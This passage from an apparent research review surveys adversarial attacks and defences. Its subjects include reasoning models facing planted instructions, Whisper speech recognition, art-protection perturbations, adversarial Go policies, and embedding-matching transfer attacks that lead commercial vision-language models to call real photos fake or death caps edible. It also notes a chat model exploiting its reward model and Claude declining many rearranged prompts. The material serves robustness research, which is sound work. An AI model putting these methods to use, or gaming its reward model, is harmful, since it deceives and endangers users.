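where C and s are constants for that model. If s were 1, doubling D would double A, and neither side would gain when both doubled their spending. In every model tested, s was below 1. With an s of 0.5, for example, doubling D raises A by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubles spending succeeds more than 2% of the time. The defender would have to spend four times as much to double the attacker's costs.

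This comparison concerns growth, and the total computation a defender needs can still be modest. In one test on spam, Pythia models received adversarial training that used 0.001% of the computation of their original training. An attack that used 0.0001% of the original training's computation on each email succeeded half the time before the adversarial training and less than 10% of the time afterwards. The entire adversarial training therefore used only ten times as much computation as the attack on a single email.

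### Whether larger models could favour the defender

Howe and colleagues still think that defenders could eventually win. Attackers gain on defenders at any fixed model size, but in the main comparison the balance shifts towards the defender as models get larger. A defender could keep moving to larger models as well as training each one for longer. If the trend continued, attacks would eventually take more compute than defence.

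Image models give this idea some support. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that AdvXL, which used adversarial training on web pictures, reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, more than ten points above earlier work.

However, there is little data on the largest language models. To keep the amount of computation similar across sizes, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and those with about 12 billion weights for only five. Forecasts for even larger models therefore depend most on the models trained for the fewest rounds. A software error also made some attacks on the largest Pythia model appear to need less computation than they did. This would have made the model seem easier to attack, so the error cannot explain the encouraging trend.

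D also leaves out the computation for originally training a larger model, counting only adversarial training. A Pythia model with ten times as many weights took about ten times as much computation to train. Developers may build larger models anyway to make them more capable, in which case the extra robustness requires little additional computation. Running a larger model also takes more computation, which raises A even if the attacker needs no more attempts.

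An attacker can avoid part of that expense by preparing the attack on a cheaper model. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, altered maths problems until DeepSeek V3 got them wrong, then tried the successful ones on DeepSeek R1, a stronger but slower model. R1 also got about 20% of these wrong.

The failure against tokens at the beginning of a text is a more serious problem for the forecast. The lines describe an attacker who keeps using the method and position that the defender trained against, but real attackers can choose others. When Howe and colleagues tested a new position or method, the balance shifted further towards the attacker. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which tested safety training in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, found that larger models took more effort to attack but did not gain equivalently in robustness.

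The experiments are good evidence for combining larger models with adversarial training against known attacks, but much weaker evidence that defenders will beat attackers who adapt.

### Training against several attacks at once

One response is to train against many attacks at once. Tamber and colleagues tried this on models that score texts. These included search models, which rank passages by relevance, and reward models, which score a chat model's answers during its training.

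In most tests on reward models, the attacker edited the worse of two answers until it scored higher than the better one. The search could take up to 512 steps, so the final text might differ greatly from the original. For sentence insertion, the researchers instead added an unrelated sentence to the better answer and counted any increase in its score as a success. The table gives the success rates against a reward model with about 3 billion weights.

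| Adversarial training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps that fit the context | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| On gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| On inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Four methods combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Most of the success rates remained high, partly because the attacker could make many edits. The number of steps an attack needed improved more. Gradient-guided swaps took 94 steps on average against the untrained model and 272 against the one with combined training, counting each failure as 512 steps. Swaps that fit the context still succeeded 97% of the time, in 83 steps on average.

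The combined training helped a retriever, a search model that compares embeddings, much less. Gradient-guided swaps still succeeded every time, but the average number of steps rose from 16 to 24.

Protection against one attack often didn't extend to others. Rerankers, which reorder a retriever's results, wrongly gave a relevant passage a higher score in 21.1% of cases when someone inserted an unrelated sentence. This figure was 23.0% after training on simple edits, but 0.2% after training on inserted sentences.

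The combined training barely affected performance on ordinary texts. The reward model's average score on standard tests fell from 63.3 to 62.9, and the search models' scores rose slightly. The combined training also helped when the reward model was used to train a chat model, which can learn to exploit the reward model's errors much as an attacker would. In one comparison, an AI judge preferred the answers of a chat model trained with the more robust reward model 46.5% of the time and those of one trained with the ordinary reward model 42.5% of the time. The rest were ties.

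### Changing the activations during training

Searching for new attacked texts at every training step is slow. Latent adversarial training avoids the search by altering the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into early layers f and later layers g, and looked for weights that solve

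min over θ of the average, over all (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

This is the formula of Mądry and colleagues, with the change δ applied to the network's activations instead of its input. Activations can vary continuously, so projected gradient descent works on them even when the input is text.

Casper and colleagues also hoped the method would protect against attacks nobody had thought of. The model's inner layers represent text more abstractly than tokens do, so one change to the activations might stand for many different changes to the wording. But some altered activations correspond to no possible text, and training on them teaches the model to resist attacks that could never happen.

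An experiment compared two forms of adversarial training on DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model trained to recognize descriptions of people being injured. One form changes the activations inside the model, and the other changes only the token embeddings. The tests used ordinary texts and misleading texts written by people. Changing the activations in the third of the model's 24 layers improved the combined measure of ordinary and robust performance by only 1.1% more than changing the embeddings.

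The advantage was much larger on ImageNet, where the researchers tested a ResNet-50 against 18 kinds of attack that were absent from its training. Latent adversarial training brought a 68% greater improvement than ordinary adversarial training. Most of the networks with ordinary adversarial training became more vulnerable to these attacks.

Latent adversarial training is therefore attractive for language models mainly because it needs less computation. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version in a chat model's safety training. It matched or beat a method based on texts found by search on nearly every measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. Howe and colleagues suggest that less computationally demanding methods of this kind could shift their comparison of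 attack and defence computation in the defender's favour.

Tests of such defences need the same caution as tests of image defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that fully or substantially defeated twelve well-known defences for language models.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can vary how many they use. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported that more reasoning made two such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to mislead, without adversarial training for the tasks they studied.

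In their main test, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage in the prompt. The attacker controlled that passage and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply it by seven. These attacks are closer to prompt injection than to adversarial examples.

With the attacker's effort held fixed, the attack's success rate in this test tended towards zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened in most tests with misleading instructions on web pages, and accuracy on altered images improved a little. Sometimes the attack became more successful at first, apparently because a model has to solve the problem before it can multiply the answer by seven, as the attack required.

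Another test came closer to an attack on an image, because the attacker could use gradients to choose the embeddings in the marked passage without having to match real tokens. The resulting embeddings could be more than a thousand times their normal size, and a few of them made success nearly certain. When Zaremba and colleagues kept the embeddings to normal size, more reasoning helped the model resist, but the attack still worked well with enough of them. They also found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to mislead. The prompt had less effect on o1-preview.

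Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models. When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that one model, QwQ-32B, ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. The prompts told the models to ignore such instructions, and Wu and colleagues think longer reasoning helped mainly by letting the models recognize and apply this rule.

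The benefit reversed when they examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. In another model, the share of cases whose reasoning showed no trace of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. This matters if an attacker can read the reasoning or the system acts on it before the final answer.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the benefit varies because extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, models that were already more robust gained the most, and differences in model size did not explain the results. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* also notes that the benefit reported by OpenAI fades when attackers can use gradients or images, but finds that reasoning can still help then. On this account, longer reasoning supplements adversarial training but cannot replace it.

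### Stray sentences and typing errors

Reasoning helps less when there is no planted instruction to recognize. Rajeev and colleagues looked for irrelevant sentences that would make a model answer wrongly when added to any maths problem. They chose three: a piece of financial advice, a remark about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. At least one of the three made DeepSeek R1 answer wrongly on 4.5% of problems, compared with a normal error rate of 1.5%.

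Part of this threefold increase may come from how errors were counted, because a model with three chances to fail is more likely to fail at least once than a model with one. If errors at the normal rate were independent, the chance of at least one error in three attempts would be about 4.4%. Used alone, the financial advice raised R1's error rate by a factor of 1.7 and the suggestive question by a factor of 2.0, while the remark about cats had no measurable effect. The additions also made R1's answers more than twice as long in 16% of cases, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run.

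Ordinary typing errors do more damage. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a typo in 10% of the words, either replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. The table shows average accuracy on four tests of reading, common sense and school maths.

| Model | Unaltered | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
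| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, lost 14.7 points to wrong-key typos with reasoning switched on, compared with 9.3 with it off. The sample for the GPT models was small, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but there is no sign here that reasoning protects against misspellings. Larger models do seem somewhat more robust. On school maths, a model with 70 billion weights lost 13 points when letters were swapped, compared with 28 for Llama-3.1-8B.

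Zhu and colleagues trace the errors to how models divide text into tokens. A common word usually has its own token, but a misspelling can break it into rare fragments that draw the model's attention away from the rest of the problem. Filler words such as "um", which lengthen a text without breaking up its words, had almost no effect.

The researchers tested whether the fragments or the misplaced attention caused the loss of accuracy by putting the original embeddings and attention back into the network. Restoring only the attention made three of the four open models less accurate. Restoring both recovered between 45 and 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the models. Spell-checking and step-by-step prompts did not consistently undo the loss.

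Some of the lost accuracy may not come from mistakes by the models. Numbers contributed most to the failures on school maths, and a wrong digit can change the problem. A model that correctly solves the altered problem would then count as wrong.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranged the text of competition maths problems in 13 fixed ways and found much smaller losses in accuracy for leading models. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while open models generally did far worse. When the text ran vertically in a winding pattern, accuracy fell to 65% for Gemini and about 1% for Qwen3, an open model. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52% on average, largely because it declined to process many of the rearranged prompts.

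The two studies used different problems, but the type of change may also explain why GPT-5.4 did so much better on rearranged text. A rearranged problem can still contain every original character, so a capable model can reconstruct it. A typing error can destroy information. Neither study tuned its changes to a particular model, so an attacker who searched for the most damaging typing errors could probably cause larger losses with the same number of changed letters.

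## From 2022: speech recognisers, image generators and Go programs

An attacker can alter sound much more finely than text because a recording, like a picture, is a long list of numbers. One second of speech usually contains 16,000 numbers, and the attacker can use the model's gradients to change each one slightly.

### Faint noise and Whisper

Whisper is a family of speech recognisers, with between 39 million and 1.55 billion weights, that OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI used standard training on up to about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, and Whisper is unusually robust to background noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether it is equally robust to noise designed to cause errors.

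They measured loudness in decibels:

signal-to-noise ratio = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

where x is the speech and δ the added noise. At 40 decibels the speech is 100 times as large as the noise, at 35 it is 56 times as large, and at 0 the two are equal. The attack was white-box PGD with 200 steps, on 75 recordings of people reading English aloud. The table gives word error rates for the multilingual versions. This rate counts wrong, missing and extra words and divides them by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100%.

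| Version | Weights | Unaltered | Random noise, 0 dB | Attack, 40 dB | Attack, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Base | 74 million | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

At every model size, the attack at 40 decibels did slightly more damage than random noise a hundred times as large. Larger models did much better against both, but the largest still got about a third of the words wrong under the 40-decibel attack.

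More training data seems to have helped only against random noise. Olivier and Raj ran the same tests on a recogniser with 165 million weights, trained on far less speech. Its error rate under random noise was 89.1%, compared with 52.0% for the small version of Whisper. Under the attack at 35 decibels, the two error rates were nearly equal, at 75.9% and 75.4%.

In a targeted test, the researchers tried to make Whisper output one fixed sentence whatever the speaker had said. This worked on 53 to 100% of 17 recordings, depending on the version of Whisper. For the largest version, it worked on 82% but needed louder noise, at about 27 decibels on average.

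Randomized smoothing, the defence that adds random noise before the model answers, cut the base version's error rate under the 35-decibel attack from 90.3% to 35.6%. But it raised the error rate on unaltered speech from 3.4% to 9.6%.

### A short clip that empties the transcript

*Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that adds a 0.64-second clip before the speech and leaves the speech unchanged. Whisper ends each transcript with a special marker. The researchers used gradients to find a clip that makes the model produce this marker first, so the transcript is empty. They capped the clip's amplitude at 0.02, which kept it quieter than typical speech. It probably sounds like static.

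They trained one clip for each of eight versions of Whisper, from tiny to medium, and tested it on recordings it had not been trained on. The clips left the transcript empty for 97.8 to 99.7% of the recordings, whose transcripts otherwise averaged about 18 words. A random clip of the same length had no effect. The clips tended to fail on long recordings, but even then they removed about 85% of the words from the tiny version's transcripts and 42% from the medium version's.

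Size made little difference in this experiment, which did not include the large version. The success rate was 99.6% for the multilingual tiny version and 97.8% for the medium one, which has about twenty times as many weights. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025), a follow-up on suppressing part of a transcript, describes larger versions as more robust but reports tests on only two of the smallest.

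### Defended speech recognisers

Adversarial training stops both kinds of attack if the attacker does not adapt. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed attacks on the ordinary small version of Whisper and then played the same audio to defended versions. One kind of attack adds noise to the recording. The other, which is new, converts the speech into features (numbers that describe its sounds), changes those by up to 10% of their overall size, and has a second network rebuild the audio. The table gives word error rates in English.

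| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Cleaning with a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Muting clip | 99.5% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Altered features | 75.4% | 71.3% | 70.9% |

Rebuilding the audio without the attack gave an error rate of 6.6%, so rebuilding alone does little harm. Ten volunteers who transcribed the attacked recordings got 5.5% of the words wrong, and they heard no difference from the original in 86% of pairs. In a small test with a loudspeaker and smartphones, the attacked recordings gave an error rate of 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered speech played the same way.

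As with images, adversarial training protected the model only against the kind of change it was trained on. Even the 8.7% for PGD is probably too favourable, because Liao and colleagues did not recompute the attack on the defended model.

The new attack also transferred to the large version of Whisper, with an error rate of 53%, and to two CTC recognisers, with error rates of about 40%. CTC models label short slices of sound instead of writing a transcript word by word. Transfer from CTC models to Whisper is harder. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports that attacks built on CTC models failed against Whisper even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, where the noise has a tenth the amplitude of the speech. One suggested reason is that Whisper predicts each word partly from the words before it, which can override a few corrupted sounds. Neither result shows how well these attacks would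 work on commercial speech services.

### Perturbations that protect pictures

With image generators, perturbations are often defensive. Someone can fine-tune a diffusion model on a few of an artist's pictures until it imitates the artist's style. Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth are tools that try to disrupt this training by adding small perturbations to pictures before they are published.

Most such generators first use an encoder to compress a picture into a shorter list of numbers, and a second network, the denoiser, then works on that list. Glaze and Mist attack the encoder. In simplified form, they look for the change δ that minimizes

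‖E(x + δ) − E(t)‖ while keeping δ small

where E is the encoder, x the artist's picture and t a picture in another style. A person still sees x, but the generator receives numbers that resemble those for t and learns the wrong style. Anti-DreamBooth instead makes the denoiser's errors as large as possible.

The artist is therefore in the attacker's position, and the protection fails if the altered picture does not mislead the model. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested how easily a forger could defeat the protection. They trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists. Annotators compared its imitations with those of a model trained on the unprotected originals. If they preferred the imitations from protected art half the time, the protection had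 achieved nothing, while a rate near zero would mean that it worked.

Adding random noise and then enlarging and sharpening the pictures with an ordinary upscaling program brought the median above 40% for all three tools. Glaze did badly even when nobody tried to remove it. Annotators preferred 30% of the imitations made from Glaze-protected art, apparently because the researchers' training script differed slightly from the one in Glaze's own tests. Protection also varied greatly between artists, who cannot check how well it works for them.

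The annotators were not artists, and ten artists is a small sample. Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which resists these particular methods, but it cannot protect pictures already online with an older version's perturbations.

### Editing and the advantage of moving second

Other tools aim to stop a generator from editing a picture. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on 2,100 editing tasks, using perturbations of size 16/255 that targeted Stable Diffusion 1.5. The scores below measure how far edits of the protected pictures were from edits of the clean originals, so lower scores mean weaker protection. For comparison, unprotected pictures scored 14.4 after JPEG compression.

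| Protection | No processing | JPEG compression | Redrawn by another generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPaint | 78.8 | 37.6 | 21.1 |
| Mist | 71.8 | 47.2 | 29.9 |
| PhotoGuard | 69.9 | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| AdvDM | 60.4 | 49.8 | 24.5 |
| DiffusionGuard | 53.5 | 28.7 | 19.9 |
| SDS | 42.6 | 38.9 | 22.2 |

JPEG compression, which many websites apply anyway, removed about half of AdvPaint's effect by this measure but less than a tenth of SDS's. Redrawing the picture with a generator of a different design worked much better. But an older cleaning method, IMPRESS, made the forger's edits worse for five of the six tools.

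The unprocessed perturbations worked almost as well on Stable Diffusion 2.0 as on version 1.5, so they transfer between closely related models. A perturbation that fails to fool one classifier stays in the picture and may fool the next. But a generator that isn't affected by the perturbation redraws the picture without it, and anyone can then edit the new copy with any model.

Cleaning inputs has a poor record as a defence for classifiers, but it works well against the perturbations artists add to protect their images. This is probably because whoever acts second has the advantage. An attacker can study a classifier's cleaning step and design a perturbation that survives it, whereas an artist has to publish first, and a forger can then choose a cleaning method that works. The fragility of these protections is therefore not evidence that image generators are robust.

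The forger can study the protection tools too. *LightShed*, presented at a security conference in 2025, runs public tools on pictures to learn the patterns they add. It detected, with no false alarms, 99.98% of pictures altered by NightShade, a related tool that aims to make models learn false associations (University of Cambridge, 2025). LightShed can also remove the perturbations that NightShade and Glaze add.

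*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes protective perturbations designed to survive cleaning by diffusion models. They outlasted earlier perturbations in the paper's tests. But as with the earlier ones, a forger can try cleaning methods that the designers did not anticipate.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

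Go programs play far better than people, which makes them useful for testing whether the other systems fail because they are not yet good enough at their tasks. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and researchers measure the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top European professional, and it lost all 1,000 games to the adversary in that setting, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies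 in Go*.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. It lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, because KataGo does not detect the danger in time. The same trick worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

These games are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense, because the adversary can make any legal move, however strange the resulting position, whereas an attacked photograph stays close to the original. In both cases, the program gets wrong something that a person can easily get right.

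### Three defences for Go

Go should be an easy place to build a robust program. The adversary has few legal moves to choose from, and a program that never blunders would also be a better player, so robustness need not reduce ordinary skill. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Hand-made positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, well under 1%, from positions that showed the ring trick.
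- **Repeated adversarial training.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.
- **A different architecture.** They built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case KataGo's convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, was the cause.

The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research organisation that led the work.

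| Defence | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
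| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these settings except the transformer's are well above the point at which KataGo becomes superhuman. The transformer program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

The defences did make attacks harder. KataGo learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained against, and extra search nearly defeated the separately trained adversary. But small variations on the ring kept working, even though people find them no harder to answer than the original. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Training that adversary took 6% as much computation as training the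 KataGo it beat.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play may be the cause, since a program that only plays equally strong opponents has little reason to explore positions that a weak but cunning opponent would set up. Their transformer also learned by self-play, so the experiment cannot separate this explanation from a general weakness of deep networks. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or using methods in which a program plays many different opponents.

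Nobody appears to have published a new test of these three defences in 2025 or 2026. The best-known claim since then is anecdotal. In the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026), the champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool, but he gave no win rates. In August 2026, KataGo's developers added transformer networks to their main training run, which they described as stronger and more efficient than the earlier models. The 2024 transformer's 78% loss rate is a reason to test the new networks against freshly trained adversaries before assuming that they are also safer.

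## From 2023: altered images against commercial vision-language models

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept images, but their developers keep the weights private, so outsiders cannot calculate the gradients. Researchers mostly attack these systems by transfer, which means altering images to fool a model they can access and then trying those images on the private one. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues found that their strongest attack transferred badly even between two copies of the same classifier.

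The first results on commercial chatbots were modest too. *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023) reports that pictures altered using open models made Bard, then Google's chatbot, give a wrong description 22% of the time. By 2026 the best attacks could make most commercial models describe a different picture chosen by the attacker, which is harder than just causing a wrong description.

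Open vision-language models are easier targets because an attacker can run projected gradient descent (PGD) on the model itself. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used PGD to alter pictures, then tested how well LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision answered questions about them. Both models lost accuracy. Llama was less accurate before the attack but lost less under it, especially with larger changes, so higher accuracy on unaltered pictures did not bring more robustness. However, the comparison covers only two models, and Llama had less accuracy to lose.

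### How the attack works without the target model

The attacker starts with a picture x and wants the target model to respond as if it were a different picture, t. Let f₁ to f_k be open vision encoders, usually versions of CLIP. The attacker looks for the change δ that maximizes

cos(f₁(x + δ), f₁(t)) + … + cos(f_k(x + δ), f_k(t)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Each cosine is close to 1 when an encoder gives the altered picture nearly the same embedding as t. The attacker runs the search with PGD and doesn't need the commercial model until the picture is finished. Because CLIP embeds pictures and captions in the same space, t can also be a phrase.

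Glaze uses much the same idea to protect artists' pictures. It moves their embeddings towards a different, chosen style, whereas the attack on DINOv2 described earlier only pushed an embedding away from its starting point.

Researchers have known the technique since 2016. Zhang and colleagues added nothing new to it so that their results would show the least an attacker can achieve.

### Why the changes carry over to other models

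An image that fools CLIP need not fool a model with a different encoder. One likely reason it often does is that different encoders learn to arrange pictures in similar ways. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested this on 1,000 pictures with captions. Suppose X and Y hold two encoders' embeddings of the same pictures, one row per picture, with the average subtracted. Their measure of similarity is

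‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common. The later layers of two CLIP encoders turned out to resemble those of the encoders in two open vision-language models, LLaVA v1.6 and InternVL 3.5. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that such a resemblance does not guarantee that an attack will transfer, and nobody outside the companies can make the same measurement on GPT or Claude.

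Zhang and colleagues started from random noise and changed it until its CLIP embedding matched the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". A figure resembling Musk with a cigarette appeared in the noise, along with fragments of the words. When they gave the result to xAI's Grok 4.2 and asked for a new image based on it, Grok produced a realistic picture of Musk smoking. They concluded that these attacks encode recognizable concepts, which any model with an encoder similar enough to CLIP will pick up. An ordinary attack has to stay close to an original picture, so the concept is less visible there than in this demonstration.

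In another test, they showed Claude Opus 4.6 a picture of a woman beside a copy they had altered towards a picture of a man. Claude described two people of different genders. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT also took the pictures to show different people. When asked which picture had been manipulated, the models chose correctly because of its visible noise, but they still did not connect it with the original. Google's reverse image search also returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump.

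Early transfer attacks often failed because they fitted the surrogate too closely. Zhao and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the gradient for one cropped view of a picture into two parts:

g = μ + ξ

Here μ is common to all views and ξ belongs to that view alone. Only μ is likely to be useful against an unfamiliar model. In vision transformers, ξ is very large. Even when two crops shared most of their pixels, their gradients had a similarity below 0.1, because a small shift changes the contents of every patch. Averaging over K views leaves μ unchanged and, if the ξ parts are unrelated, divides their variance by K. Athalye and colleagues used the same principle to defeat defences that resized pictures at random. Using several encoders serves a similar purpose, because a change that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one.

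### False answers about events, people and products

Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in what these errors could lead users to believe. They chose eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the attacks of September 11, 2001. They altered each photograph to move its embedding towards that of the phrase "fake news", changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. Then they asked each of six models five times whether each photograph was authentic, and used another language model to sort the answers.

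| Model | Developer | Answers that called the event fake |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | Google | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | xAI | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 37.5% |

Each figure summarizes 40 answers, so Claude gave the wrong answer 15 times. Claude and Qwen both resisted in most cases, although the paper's text describes Claude as the only model that did. For seven of the eight photographs, every model gave the wrong answer at least once in five attempts.

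Zhang and colleagues report no results for the unaltered photographs, so it is unclear how often the models would have labelled those fake. A bigger problem is that the pictures really had been altered. ChatGPT replied that the moon landing image appeared "altered / synthetic", an answer that the noise alone could also explain. A useful control would be to move the same photographs towards an unrelated phrase. If the models still labelled them fake, the noise would be the better explanation.

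The researchers also altered photographs of ten public figures to make each person resemble each of the other nine, which gave 90 pictures. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refuse to identify people, so the test covered four other models.

| Model | Named the intended person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
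| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |

This test also has no baseline on the original photographs, which matters more for the right-hand column. If a model would not have recognized someone in the original photograph, its failure is still counted as a success for the attack. But a model would rarely name the one other celebrity the researchers had picked unless the attack had worked. The attack succeeded more often when the two people were of the same gender. It almost never produced the intended name at 4/255, and it produced that name much more often at 16/255 than at 8/255.

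The shopping tests do include a comparison with unaltered pictures. All the models preferred a $440 Casio watch to a $50 watch from an entry-level brand. After Zhang and colleagues altered the cheap watch's picture to resemble a Rolex, all of them recommended the cheap one. In another test, every model at first preferred an Apple Watch to a less expensive Samsung. Altering the Apple Watch's picture by only 4/255, to resemble a toy watch made of candy, reversed the choice of most models. Each result comes from a single pair of products, but the second suggests that 4/255 can be enough when the attacker only has to make one thing look worse than another.

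Some errors could injure people. For example, Grok classified death cap mushrooms in a photograph as safe to eat because the altered image resembled edible oyster mushrooms. Zhang et al. and Nie et al. also report that altered images often get past automated content checks.

Average success rates may understate the risk from a patient attacker, who can try many pictures in private and publish only those that work. However, a long answer can reveal the attack. Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes for their "Air Jordan styling", a description that would confuse anyone looking at the photograph.

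### Pictures that contain text

Text in an image makes the attack harder, probably because these models read text well. To disguise boxes of medicine, Zhang and colleagues had to raise the limit on pixel changes to 32/255, about an eighth of the brightness scale and four times their usual limit. At that limit, five of six models said in all five attempts that an acne drug was safe in pregnancy, though it can cause severe birth defects. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the drug and gave the correct warning.

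They also tried screenshots of news articles. Altering only the photograph fooled none of the models, because they could still read the text. Altering the whole screenshot worked better. One article reported the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki and named him in the text, yet every model except Llama 4 Maverick identified the man as Elon Musk in all attempts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 named Musk even though they had declined to identify anyone in an earlier article about an arrest.

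The wording of the question also matters. When asked about that earlier article's text instead of the person in the picture, the model read the headline and gave the right name. Legible text therefore offers some protection, but only if the model relies on it.

### Success rates on standard tests

Larger studies use ordinary photographs and a more uniform test. The researchers pair each photograph with a randomly chosen target picture, and the model under attack describes both the altered photograph and the target. Another language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a success.

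They started from 1,000 photographs and tested 24 models. At 16/255, their attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average against ten models they class as frontier commercial systems. Rates ranged from 62.3% for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for Grok. Several of the ten, including MiMo, have public weights, but the attack used only CLIP encoders.

The table shows six of the ten models under different budgets. The last two columns come from a separate test at 16/255, in which the models answered questions about 300 pictures and got partial credit for answers that only some human annotators had given. The paper labels its Grok model both 4.3 and 4.1.

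| Model | Success at 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Question score, unaltered | Question score, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 64% | 77.2% | 69.6% | 21.9% |
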